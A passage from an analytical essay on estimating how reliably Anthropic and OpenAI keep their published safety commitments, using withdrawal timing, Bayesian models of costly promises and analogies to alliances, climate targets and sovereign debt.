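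Karnofsky is right that the text had always let Anthropic amend the policy, and Anthropic published the new version with its reasons. But his private expectation of drastic change didn't help readers of the 2023 version, who saw the word "commit" and an exception for extreme emergencies. The critics are right that people reasonably relied on the pledge, though Habryka's answer goes a little too far. A promise that its author can change still has some force if changing it has consequences for the author. Anthropic needed its board's approval and lost the trust of some of its supporters. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build stronger safeguards while the pledge lasted. But outsiders would have needed the pledge most when keeping it required a major sacrifice, and it did not last that long.

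How to record the episode depends on how one interprets it. For each interpretation, the last column shows the resulting estimate of how often Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, assuming a uniform prior and counting the ASL-3 launch as the only other case.

| Reading | Keeps and breaches | Whether promises last | Keeping rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: a policy open to revision changed, as expected | No entry | No entry | 0.67 |
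| Critics: Anthropic broke its word on 24 February 2026 | One breach | No entry | 0.50 |
| Anthropic withdrew a promise before its trigger | No entry | One withdrawal | 0.67 |

The third reading fits the definitions best. No trigger had occurred, so Anthropic had not breached the pledge, but it had withdrawn a promise that people were relying on. The critics' reading is defensible for someone who thinks Anthropic also promised, through its employees' statements, not to change the pledge. An outsider who takes that view should not also count the event as a withdrawal, because that would lower the reliability estimate twice for the same event.

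GovAI was less worried about the change because it already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If GovAI was right, the rewrite removed a probable future breach, and the share of promises Anthropic keeps will look higher than it would have if the pledge had stayed in force.

### Changes made close to a trigger

A lab that rewrites a promise years before it matters may simply have learned something. A rewrite a week before the trigger deserves more suspicion, because by then the lab knows what keeping the promise would involve. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI changed, or began to change, six promises around the time their triggers arrived or drew near.

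| Promise | What the lab did | Trigger | Timing of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dropped it, 31 March 2025 | Launch with ASL-3 safeguards, 22 May 2025 | 52 days before |
| Anthropic: protect ASL-3 models from theft by insiders | Narrowed it, 14 May 2025 | The same launch | 8 days before |
| OpenAI: safeguards for models with High capability | Added an exception about rivals, 15 April 2025 | First model treated as High, 17 July 2025 | 93 days before |
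| Anthropic: a written case that it has dealt with the risks of misaligned models once they can do junior researchers' work | Dropped it, 24 February 2026 | Never declared | 14 days after saying that the threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| Anthropic: security against state-backed thieves, or a pause | Dropped it, 24 February 2026 | Threshold for automated research declared met, 10 November 2026 | 259 days before |
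| OpenAI: halt development at Critical capability | Announced a rewrite, 18 August 2026 | Possible Critical capability in Astra, 7 August 2026 | 11 days after |

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard by editing one footnote. Until 14 May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model past its safeguards) than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

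That is a sensible argument, but Anthropic could have made it at any time in the previous year and a half. It changed its policy eight times in the 1,023 days between the first version and version 3.4. If the changes had come at random, the chance of one falling within a given eight days would have been about 6%, so this change was probably connected to the launch. Anthropic may not have been evading the standard, because staff preparing a launch have to check each requirement closely, often for the first time, and would then notice one that made little sense. An outsider can't tell from the date alone whether they found the requirement pointless or couldn't meet it.

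One way to handle such cases is to judge the lab by the text in force a fixed time before the trigger, such as six months. Under that rule, the launch of Claude Opus 4 still counts as a kept promise on filters against weapons misuse. It becomes a silent trigger on security, because Anthropic has not said whether its protections would have met the earlier standard. The outsider should apply the rule to every lab and every change, including those that make a promise stricter, since a lab may need more than a few days to meet a new requirement.

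Press accounts made OpenAI's exception sound broader than it is. Fortune wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that the rival release a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", and says only that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. The further conditions described earlier also apply, including a public acknowledgement, so outsiders should hear about it if OpenAI uses the exception. The timing is still notable, because two months before adding the exception, OpenAI had written in the system card for its deep research tool that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, which would make them High.

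OpenAI's promise has an exception for when a rival releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards first, so whether the promise still stands depends on other companies. If an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance of such a release, then the promise has at most a 60% chance of still standing in full when OpenAI's own model becomes that dangerous.

The rewrite of OpenAI's framework is the only change in the table that came after the trigger, and it seems to be making the framework stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says the company is already rewriting the document. OpenAI wrote only that it "will evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect what future models can do. It also announced new monitoring for models in training, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. OpenAI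 applied the existing framework when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, so the 2025 wording is the right standard for judging what it did about Astra.

The most important row is probably the one about state-backed thieves. Anthropic's old policy required security against them for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 3.0 kept almost the same threshold but moved the security requirement into the recommendations for the whole industry. Less than nine months later, Anthropic said in its securities filing that the threshold had been met. Under the old policy, it would have had to reach that level of security, pause, or invoke its exception about rivals. Nobody knows which it would have chosen, and the record of kept and broken promises doesn't include this case.

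Twenty days after that filing, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, partly to improve the security of its model weights. This resembles what the old pledge required, although the delay was much shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind. A lab can behave roughly as it once promised after withdrawing the promise, but outsiders could not have counted on it to do so.

### Estimating whether a promise will last

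The history of amendments gives a rough estimate of the first factor. The simplest method is to divide the number of withdrawals by the number of years for which the promises were in force, which gives a yearly rate h. If the rate is constant,

**P(promise still stands after t years) = e^(−ht)**

Anthropic's pause pledge lasted 2.4 years before the company withdrew it. OpenAI has had some form of promise to halt at Critical capability since December 2023, about 3 years. Together that is one withdrawal in 5.4 years, so h, the yearly rate of withdrawal, is about 0.19, and a similar promise has about a 69% chance of lasting two years. But one withdrawal is very little evidence. A 90% interval for h runs from about 0.01 to 0.88, which puts the chance of lasting two years anywhere from 17% to 98%.

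An outsider should track each promise separately, and count it as still standing if it commits the lab to at least as much as before. Counting every new version of a policy as a withdrawal would be a mistake, because some changes make the policy stricter. Several of Anthropic's eight changes did, such as the one in April 2026 that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in external reviews.

The assumption that promises change at a constant rate is also doubtful. While a promise's trigger is far off, the promise barely constrains the lab, so the lab has little reason to change it. The pressure to change it grows as the trigger gets closer. An estimate based on calendar time will therefore tend to overstate the chance that a promise is still in force when its trigger is reached.

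Counting promises by trigger avoids this problem. The table lists six promises, and a seventh is Anthropic's promise to put filters on models that might help with weapons, which survived in substance until its trigger. Three of the seven were still in force when it mattered: the filters, OpenAI's safeguards for High capability, and its halt at Critical. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of (3 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 0.44. The estimate falls to 0.33 if OpenAI's exception about rivals counts as a withdrawal, and rises to 0.50 if the two promises that Anthropic dropped on 24 February count as one decision.

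All three figures are probably too low, because the table came from a search for changes. Small promises that survive, like Anthropic's promise to publish sabotage reports for its later models, attract little notice. To correct for this, an outsider could list every promise in an old version of each lab's policy and check which were still there when their trigger conditions were met. This is fairly easy for Anthropic, which publishes its old versions and marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones. A lab that overwrites its old policy without keeping a log would look more stable than Anthropic only because its changes are harder to find.

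### Thresholds that tests cannot settle

Anthropic says its biological tests leave it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high, because someone who can answer questions about a pathogen may still be unable to make one. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

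In that zone a lab's behaviour depends largely on where its policy puts the burden of proof. Suppose ten models in a row each have a 30% chance of having crossed a threshold, and no available test can narrow this down. About three of them will have crossed it. If the policy requires the lab to act unless it can rule the danger out, the lab will act on all ten, catching those three and delaying about seven safe models. It will act on none if the policy requires action only once the danger is established. With the same models and tests, the chance of recognising a trigger therefore drops from 100% under the first policy to zero under the second.

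Anthropic used the more cautious rule for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI used it for Astra. OpenAI concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the rule let it act that much sooner than if it had waited for the conclusion.

The rule for automated research has moved the other way. Anthropic used to have to rule out that a model had reached this threshold too, but in February 2026 it wrote that doing so with confidence was becoming harder, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the lower research threshold with the higher one, which applies once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it. Readers pointed out that the new threshold, doubling the rate of progress, could mean doubling how much researchers get done or doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. In April Anthropic chose the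 second meaning, which probably takes longer to reach because progress also depends on computing power, which faster researchers can't supply.

Each of these decisions has a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 because it did not want to rely on subjective judgements alone. But an evasive lab could take the same steps. It could keep asking for better evidence, knowing that each study would be out of date before it finished, and never technically miss a trigger.

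Karnofsky and GovAI both point out that a lab has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if the consequences are severe. Declaring that a model could dramatically speed up research might have meant a long pause under Anthropic's old policy, but under the new one it mainly means security projects, monitoring and reports. Anthropic made that declaration within nine months. One case isn't enough to show that the milder consequences were the reason, especially as the models were also getting much better. But if they helped, the new policy made Anthropic more likely to recognise that a threshold has been crossed, but less likely to be bound by a strong promise when it does.

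For a rough estimate of the second factor, an outsider can list the thresholds that a lab eventually declared crossed, or that someone else showed it had crossed, and check whether the lab acted in time. Anthropic and OpenAI have three main cases between them. Anthropic's biological threshold and OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold count as recognised in time. Anthropic's automated research threshold counts as late, by the company's own admission. With two successes in three cases, Laplace's rule gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.6. This is probably too high, because the list omits any threshold that a model crossed without anyone noticing.

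### How often countries honour their alliances

Political scientists have faced similar problems in measuring whether countries keep their promises to fight for one another. In *Interstate Alliances* (1980), Alan Sabrosky looked at alliances between 1816 and 1965 in which a member went to war. He found that the member's allies fought alongside it only 27% of the time, which made alliances look almost worthless.

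For *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell examined the terms of alliance treaties. Many treaties did not require an ally to fight in the war that broke out. Some promised only neutrality, and others applied only to a particular enemy or region. The researchers counted only wars that met a treaty's conditions and compared each country's behaviour with what it had specifically promised. They found that countries honoured their obligations 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

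Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended this approach through 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018) and found a lower rate, about 50%. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. Countries honoured 78% of neutrality agreements and 74% of promises to join an attack, but only 41% of promises to defend an ally and 37% of promises not to attack one another.

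The lesson about reading the text applies almost unchanged to AI labs. Sabrosky's method resembles counting every dangerous incident without a pause as a failure, and the result could be wrong by a factor of nearly three. The differences between kinds of promise also support keeping separate estimates for publishing documents, adding safeguards and stopping work. The percentages themselves are not a useful prior for labs, because a government deciding whether to go to war faces a very different choice from a company deciding whether to delay a product, and the fall after 1945 shows that a rate from one period may not hold in another.

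The alliance figures also have a selection effect, but it works in the opposite direction from the one at AI labs. In *Alliance Formation and War* (1995), Alastair Smith argued that an aggressor is more likely to attack a country whose allies it expects to stay out. Firm alliances deter attacks, so wars mostly test the shaky ones. Suppose 80 firm alliances would each hold 95% of the time and 20 shaky ones would each hold 30% of the time. If rivals challenge 4 firm alliances and 10 shaky ones, about 7 of the 14 hold on average, a rate of 49%, although the average for all 100 alliances is 82%.

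A record of AI triggers tends to make labs look more reliable than they are, whereas a record of wars tends to make alliances look less reliable. Attackers may test an alliance because they doubt it, but AI triggers arrive when models improve, whether the promise is firm or shaky. The lab can also withdraw promises it doubts it would keep. If a lab had the same mixture of 80 firm promises and 20 shaky ones, withdrew 10 of the shaky ones and then faced a trigger for each of the rest, it would keep about 79 out of 90, or 88%, compared with 82% if it had withdrawn nothing.

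In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that countries were more likely to violate an alliance if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it. Similarly, a change in a lab's leadership, ownership or competitive position is a reason to lower the estimated probability that its older promises will last, even if their text has not changed yet.

### What happened to companies' climate targets for 2020

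Corporate emissions targets are a closer comparison, because companies set them voluntarily and reported their own progress. *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes*, by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), covers 1,041 companies with targets due in 2020. About 60% of the companies met their targets and 9% missed them. The other 31% stopped reporting on their targets without giving an outcome.

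Based on reported outcomes alone, companies met 87% of their targets (60 out of 69). If all the targets that disappeared were failures, the true figure would be 60%. It is likely somewhere in between, because some of the companies that stopped reporting had probably been bought or had replaced an old target with a tougher one. But the targets that disappeared outnumbered the admitted failures by more than three to one, so an outsider who ignored them would miss most of the possible failures.

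The companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of the failure for only three of the companies that missed, and no significant reaction from the stock market or in environmental ratings. The companies' press coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets, so a company could benefit from making a promise even if it later dropped it.

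AI labs get much more scrutiny than companies with climate targets, at least for their main promises. Newspapers reported Anthropic's change in February 2026 within days, and critics were still arguing about it in April. The climate study is a better guide to minor promises, such as the one to define tests for the next safety level, because few people outside the field would have noticed if it was dropped. A missing result for a 2020 climate target is suspicious because the target falls due that year whatever the company does, whereas a safety promise that a lab drops early might never have applied, since it takes effect only if the lab's models become dangerous. An outsider should therefore be quicker to count a vanished climate target as a probable failure than a withdrawn safety promise, unless the trigger for the safety promise was already close.

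### Labs that promise nothing testable

Selection bias starts when a lab decides what to promise, before any promise changes. If a lab's framework says only that it will take appropriate measures, no one can demonstrate a breach. Anthropic has a longer list of amendments, shortfalls and disputed cases than most of its rivals, partly because it wrote down more commitments and logged its changes. A tracker that only counts breaches and withdrawals will rank Anthropic below a company that never promised to pause.

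Countries comply with treaties at high rates, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that this is often because the treaties require little more than what the countries would have done anyway. The same may be true of Anthropic's new public goals, which the company chose to be "ambitious yet achievable". Within 37 days of publishing them, it had achieved two, the launch of some security research projects and an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the first with more detailed goals. A lab can build up a long record of success on goals like these, but the record is little evidence of whether it would stop training a dangerous model.

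How outsiders react to withdrawn promises will affect what labs promise next. If outsiders treat every withdrawal as a betrayal, cautious companies will learn to promise less, which is close to the lesson Karnofsky drew from the old policy. If outsiders ignore withdrawals, companies can get credit for a strong promise and drop it before it requires any sacrifice, as many did with their climate targets.

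Scoring labs by danger instead of by promise reduces the problem. The outsider draws up one list of dangers for all the labs, such as help with biological weapons, theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, then estimates how likely each lab is to have an adequate promise in force for each danger and keep it. A lab that has promised nothing about a danger has a reliability of zero there by definition, however safely it behaves. Suppose one lab has promises covering five dangers, each with a reliability of 50%, while another has a single promise with a reliability of 95%. On average, the first lab will keep its promises on 2.5 of the five dangers and the second on 0.95, even though the first will almost certainly have more failures.

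## Weighing each case by what it cost the lab

If an outsider only counts kept promises, a lab that published a document on time scores the same as one that stopped training its best model for three months. The first lab gave up very little, so its record is poor evidence of what it would do in the second lab's position. The outsider therefore has to estimate what a lab gave up to keep each promise (time, revenue, position against rivals) and subtract what it gained by being seen to keep it.

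### A limit on what the lab will give up

In the simplest model, each lab has a limit on the cost it will accept to keep a promise, and it breaks the promise when the cost exceeds that limit. A kept promise therefore shows that the limit is higher than what keeping it cost, and a broken one shows that the limit is lower than what keeping it would have cost.

Suppose an outsider thinks the longest delay a lab would accept to keep a promise is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 52 weeks. The chance that the lab would accept a 26-week delay is then 50%. If the lab keeps a promise that delays it by one week, its limit must be between 1 and 52 weeks, and the chance rises to 26/51, or 51%. Keeping nine more promises that each cause a one-week delay leaves the chance at 51%. But keeping one that causes a 13-week delay raises it to 26/39, or 67%.

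In this model, only the largest sacrifice the lab made to keep its commitment and the smallest one it refused to make matter. If a lab accepts a delay of 6 weeks and refuses one of 20, its limit is somewhere in between, and the times it accepted shorter delays add no information. If it accepts 20 weeks and later refuses 6, no single limit fits both decisions. Either the outsider has misjudged the size of one of the sacrifices, or the limit has changed, perhaps because the lab has new owners or a closer rival.

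### Three cheap keeps and an expensive one

Real labs are less predictable than this, since a robust lab may break a commitment that takes little sacrifice to keep, and an opportunistic lab may keep one that takes a large sacrifice. A model with two types of lab allows for both. Suppose a robust lab keeps its commitment 95% of the time when the sacrifice is small and 90% of the time when it is large, while the figures for an opportunistic lab are 90% and 20%. The outsider starts by treating the two types as equally likely.

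When a lab gives up little by keeping its commitment, the robust type keeps it with probability 0.95 and the other type with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the case barely favours the robust type. When the lab has to give up a lot, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.20, and the ratio is 4.5. It would take 28 cases of the first kind to provide as much evidence as one of the second.

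| Record | Probability that the commitment is robust | Chance of a keep at the next expensive trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Three cheap keeps | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Three cheap keeps and an expensive keep | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Three cheap keeps and an expensive breach | 0.13 | 0.29 |

If a lab has kept three promises that required little sacrifice, Laplace's rule gives a 0.80 chance that it will keep a fourth, however much sacrifice that one requires. The two-type model gives 0.93 if the fourth promise also requires little sacrifice and 0.58 if it requires a lot. For someone worried about dangerous models, 0.58 is the relevant figure.

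The result depends most on how often an opportunistic lab would keep an expensive promise. If it would do so half the time instead of a fifth, keeping one would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and the probability that the commitment is robust would reach 0.68 instead of 0.84. Nobody has measured this number for AI labs, so anyone using an estimate should state it as openly as a prior.

Outsiders often don't know whether a promise was expensive to keep. If the chance that it was expensive is 50%, a robust lab would keep it 92.5% of the time (halfway between 95% and 90%) and an opportunistic lab 55% of the time, a ratio of 1.7. If the chance is only 25%, the ratio falls to 1.3. Doubt about the cost therefore removes most of the value, as evidence, of a lab keeping an expensive promise. Seeing the lab keep its promise also makes it less likely that doing so was expensive, because an opportunistic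 lab keeps cheap promises far more often than expensive ones. If the two types of lab are equally likely, the chance that the promise was expensive to keep falls from 50% to 37% once the lab has kept it.

### Why an opportunist keeps cheap promises

Economists have good reasons to expect an opportunistic lab to keep most of the promises that are easy to keep, as the 90% figure assumes. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel modelled a decision-maker who relies on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy usually does too at first, because the decision-maker will act only on the word of someone with a good record. Their records therefore look alike until a sufficiently important decision comes along, when the enemy lies and the decision-maker never trusts that adviser again.

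*Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, both from 1982, reach a similar conclusion about businesses. A chain has shops in many towns, and a challenger in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. Fighting a challenger with a price war costs the chain more than sharing that town would. A few chains fight every challenger anyway. An ordinary chain will fight early challengers, if any appear, so that later ones believe it is one of those few.

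In Kreps and Wilson's version, suppose a challenger gains as much from entering unopposed as it loses in a price war. It then stays out if the probability that the chain is a type that always fights exceeds 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left. That threshold is about one in a thousand with ten towns left and 12.5% with three left. An ordinary chain therefore protects its reputation while many towns remain, and gives in near the end, when its reputation has few uses left.

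A lab that expects to need the trust of regulators, customers and recruits for years has a reason to keep its promises, whatever its leaders think about safety. It will break one when the immediate gain exceeds the value of being trusted afterwards. For an AI company, that could be when it is close to a decisive technical lead. Afterimage's exception for the last few months before superintelligence makes sense for this reason, but those are also the months when the commitments matter most.

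Safeguards still work even if an opportunistic lab adds them only to protect its reputation. The lab may also go on protecting its reputation for a long time if no one can tell when the last important promise will come. But an outsider should not expect the lab to keep behaving well in hard years just because it has a long record from easy ones.

### Borrowers who paid in bad times

Foreign lending to governments provides evidence on how much people learn from seeing a promise kept when keeping it is hard. Lenders can seldom force a foreign government to pay, so they have to judge its promises by its record. Michael Tomz studied three centuries of such lending in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). He divided borrowers into stalwarts, who pay in good times and bad; fair-weather borrowers, who pay only in good times; and lemons, who may default even when paying is easy.

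If a government pays its debts in good times, it is probably not a lemon, but investors can't tell whether it is a stalwart or a fair-weather borrower until they see whether it pays in a depression. Tomz found that investors reasoned this way. They took economic conditions into account and changed their opinion of a government mainly when it did something they didn't expect from its reputation. Argentina kept paying its foreign bonds in the 1930s, when most Latin American governments defaulted, and investors learned more from those payments than they could have from the same payments during the boom of the 1920s.

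The lemons are a useful addition to the two-type model. When a lab misses an easy deadline, as xAI did with its revised safety framework in 2025, outsiders have reason to wonder whether it takes its promises seriously at all. Easy promises are therefore a reasonable test for negligence, though they reveal little about how a lab would act under pressure.

The comparison is imperfect because lenders could see hard times in trade figures and tax receipts, while the pressures on an AI lab are mostly private. An outsider may not learn for months that a rival was about to overtake the lab.

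Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that countries comply with treaties partly because the treaties require little of them. They call an agreement deep if it requires a large departure from what the parties would have done without it. A party can usually gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so deeper agreements need more enforcement. High compliance with shallow agreements is therefore no reason to expect high compliance with deep ones.

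The depth of a safety commitment is the difference between what the lab promised and what it would have done anyway. A promise to test models before release is shallow if the company already tests them to find out what it can sell. A promise to stop training until the lab can protect its models from foreign intelligence agencies is very deep. If a framework contains nine promises like the first and one like the second, the lab can keep 90% of them without acting against its interests.

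### Estimating the cost from outside

An outsider should judge what a lab gave up by comparing its decision with what it would otherwise have done, using what its leaders could have known at the time. A pause that looked likely to set the lab back still counts as a large sacrifice, even if a rival had a setback a week later and the lab lost little. If a lab expected to lose three days and lost three months, its decision to pause shows only that it was willing to lose three days, though continuing the pause as the delay grew is further evidence of its commitment.

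Time is the easiest cost to estimate, and it means most when compared with the lab's lead:

**share of lead lost = (weeks the lab loses − weeks its rivals lose) / lead in weeks**

If Anthropic leads by 13 weeks, a six-week delay uses up 46% of the lead. If rivals also lose four weeks in that period, the delay uses up only 15%. A lab that is already behind can fall further behind, which may hurt it just as much.

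The length of a pause can overstate the time lost. Pausing one stage of training may not delay the finished model if another stage is the bottleneck. The lab may also continue most of its work. During its August slowdown, OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations while its largest planned run was on hold. It still planned to release Astra eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

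Safety commitments can also take up computing power. The 20% that OpenAI's new monitoring adds is measured against only the inference being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to adjusting it). If that inference made up a quarter of a lab's computing, the overhead would be 5% of the total. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the monitoring, so it will bear the cost itself. Unlike a two-week pause, the overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does, which makes the promise more demanding. The promise is also easier to break quietly, because customers would notice nothing if OpenAI cut the monitoring by half.

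According to Mills and Sabin, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams in the summer, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work. Because there was no fixed end date, Anthropic could not have known exactly how much product work it would lose.

Lost revenue is harder to judge. A lab that delays an unreleased model can keep selling its existing ones, so it loses only the revenue the new model would have added, and labs rarely publish forecasts of that amount. Outsiders can at least distinguish cases where the lab turned away a paying customer from cases where the product was not yet for sale.

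Finally, the outsider has to subtract what the lab gained. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. Amodei tells new recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If rivals copy a safeguard that put the first lab at a disadvantage, that disadvantage shrinks. It may shrink further if governments make the safeguard compulsory. Amodei presents Anthropic's November measures as first steps towards following a legal framework that the essay proposes for the whole industry.

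These gains make the measures weaker evidence of a commitment to safety, even if the measures were sincere, because a lab that cared only about recruits and regulation would also have had a reason to take them.

### What the cases of 2025 and 2026 cost

The estimates below are rough, and they combine OpenAI's three measures from July and August 2026 because their costs overlap.

| Case | What the lab gave up | What lowered the cost | Estimate |
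|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Work on filters and security | The model went on sale the same day | Low |
| OpenAI: open-weight model | A few weeks | Anyone could download the model, so there were few direct sales to lose | Low |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | Sales to the general public | Selected partners had access | Moderate |
| OpenAI: long-running model | Staff use of the model | No customers were using it | Low |
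| OpenAI: measures of July and August 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, its largest run, some Astra work, monitoring overhead | Smaller runs continued, and the breach had exposed holes that OpenAI needed to fix | Moderate |
| Anthropic: measures of summer 2026 | Several weeks of higher-risk training, new product features | Other training continued, and Anthropic also had holes to fix | Moderate |
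| OpenAI: September pause | Eleven days of frontier training | OpenAI was short of computing power for customers | Low to moderate |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Perhaps a month of sales of a newer model | An earlier Astra was already on the market | Low |
| Anthropic: delayed pretraining | At least six weeks, other work by more than 100 staff | Existing models stayed on sale | Moderate |

Anthropic probably gave up little to keep its commitment at the ASL-3 launch. It wrote in February 2026 that it had put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and that this might not remain true at higher levels. The company was defending its policy at the time, so it had some reason to play down the burden. But a lab usually gets more credit for keeping a commitment when doing so requires a sacrifice, so this statement is easier to believe than a claim of hardship would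 be. In the two-type model, the launch multiplies the odds by about 1.06.

In describing its summer measures, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down. OpenAI's claim may well be true, but the company published no figure except the 20%, and any company seeking credit for caution would describe its losses in much the same way.

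OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within five weeks of announcing the slowdown, so customers waited at most five extra weeks for the model. The delay to OpenAI's largest training run may have been more serious, but OpenAI did not say when it had planned to start that run.

OpenAI's measures also look like a bigger sacrifice because Anthropic, its main rival, was saying publicly that it had no need to slow down. Anthropic's own pause had probably begun by then, but OpenAI's leaders may not have known that. If they believed Anthropic was continuing at full speed, they were accepting a larger competitive loss than they suffered. But any company would want to protect its own systems by fixing the holes behind the Hugging Face breach before training a stronger model.

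No such emergency prompted Anthropic's delay in November. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment. Archimedes suspected that Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between pretraining runs. Moving pretraining staff during such a gap would disrupt little, but reinforcement learning and inference work would continue. Taking people off those teams therefore suggests that Anthropic made a real sacrifice, though outsiders don't know how many people came from each team or for how long.

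Only two of these cases had a written trigger. Anthropic kept its commitment in one, but lost little by doing so. The other was OpenAI's Astra slowdown, which caused the company a moderate loss but counts as keeping a commitment only on a generous reading of the framework. The voluntary measures show only that both companies will sometimes accept moderate losses of their own choosing.

### Shortages, stock market listings and rivals

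Several conditions in the second half of 2026 could have made a pause cheaper than it looked. One was a shortage of computing power, which had led OpenAI to freeze sign-ups for ChatGPT Pro. Albergotti (2026) was still discussing the shortage in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's eleven-day training pause ended. If OpenAI could use idle training hardware to serve customers, the pause would have brought in some revenue while it delayed research.

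That is possible, but OpenAI has not said what the hardware was used for. The shortage would also have made OpenAI's monitoring more expensive, because OpenAI could have sold each extra hour of computing it spent on safety. When computing is scarce, an outsider should therefore assume that a pause cost the lab less and that monitoring cost it more.

Plans to sell shares are harder to take into account. According to The Next Web's timeline of June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June, and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The call for a slowdown did not delay the release. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed. A lab that calls for a slowdown only if others join gives up nothing until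 they agree.

A company about to list its shares has a lot to lose from another security failure, so it might pause risky training to protect the listing. It might also avoid a pause, because investors like growth. Anthropic took its summer measures in this period, but because these motives conflict, the listing isn't a good reason to raise or lower the estimated cost by much. Anthropic announced its November delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to affect the price of the offering. The money it had just raised made the six weeks easier to afford, though it now had public shareholders to answer to.

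A lab also loses less if its rivals slow down at the same time. In September, after Amodei had called for slower development, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described "a rare moment" when competing labs agreed on something so critical. Siddiqui reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the same week that the company could coordinate a pause with other labs, but admitted that some might refuse. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people.

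An outsider should subtract from a lab's delay only the time that its rivals lose too, or that the lab had good reason to expect them to lose. A rival's agreement in principle doesn't count as lost time. *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI essay by Altman and Brockman, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Anthropic could reasonably have expected some sympathy from OpenAI in November, but it had no guarantee that OpenAI would wait.

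### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best candidate for a commitment that was expensive to keep comes from outside the safety frameworks. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the company to relax these terms, and Anthropic refused, according to Stanciuc's account of the court's opinion in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

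In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). The government's measures went well beyond ending a contract. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes orders for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and for military contractors to stop even unrelated business with it.

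Anthropic sued in March and has had mixed results. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had acted illegally and permanently blocked the measures before her, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On 25 September, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. It upheld a label, applied under a 2018 supply chain law, that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to.

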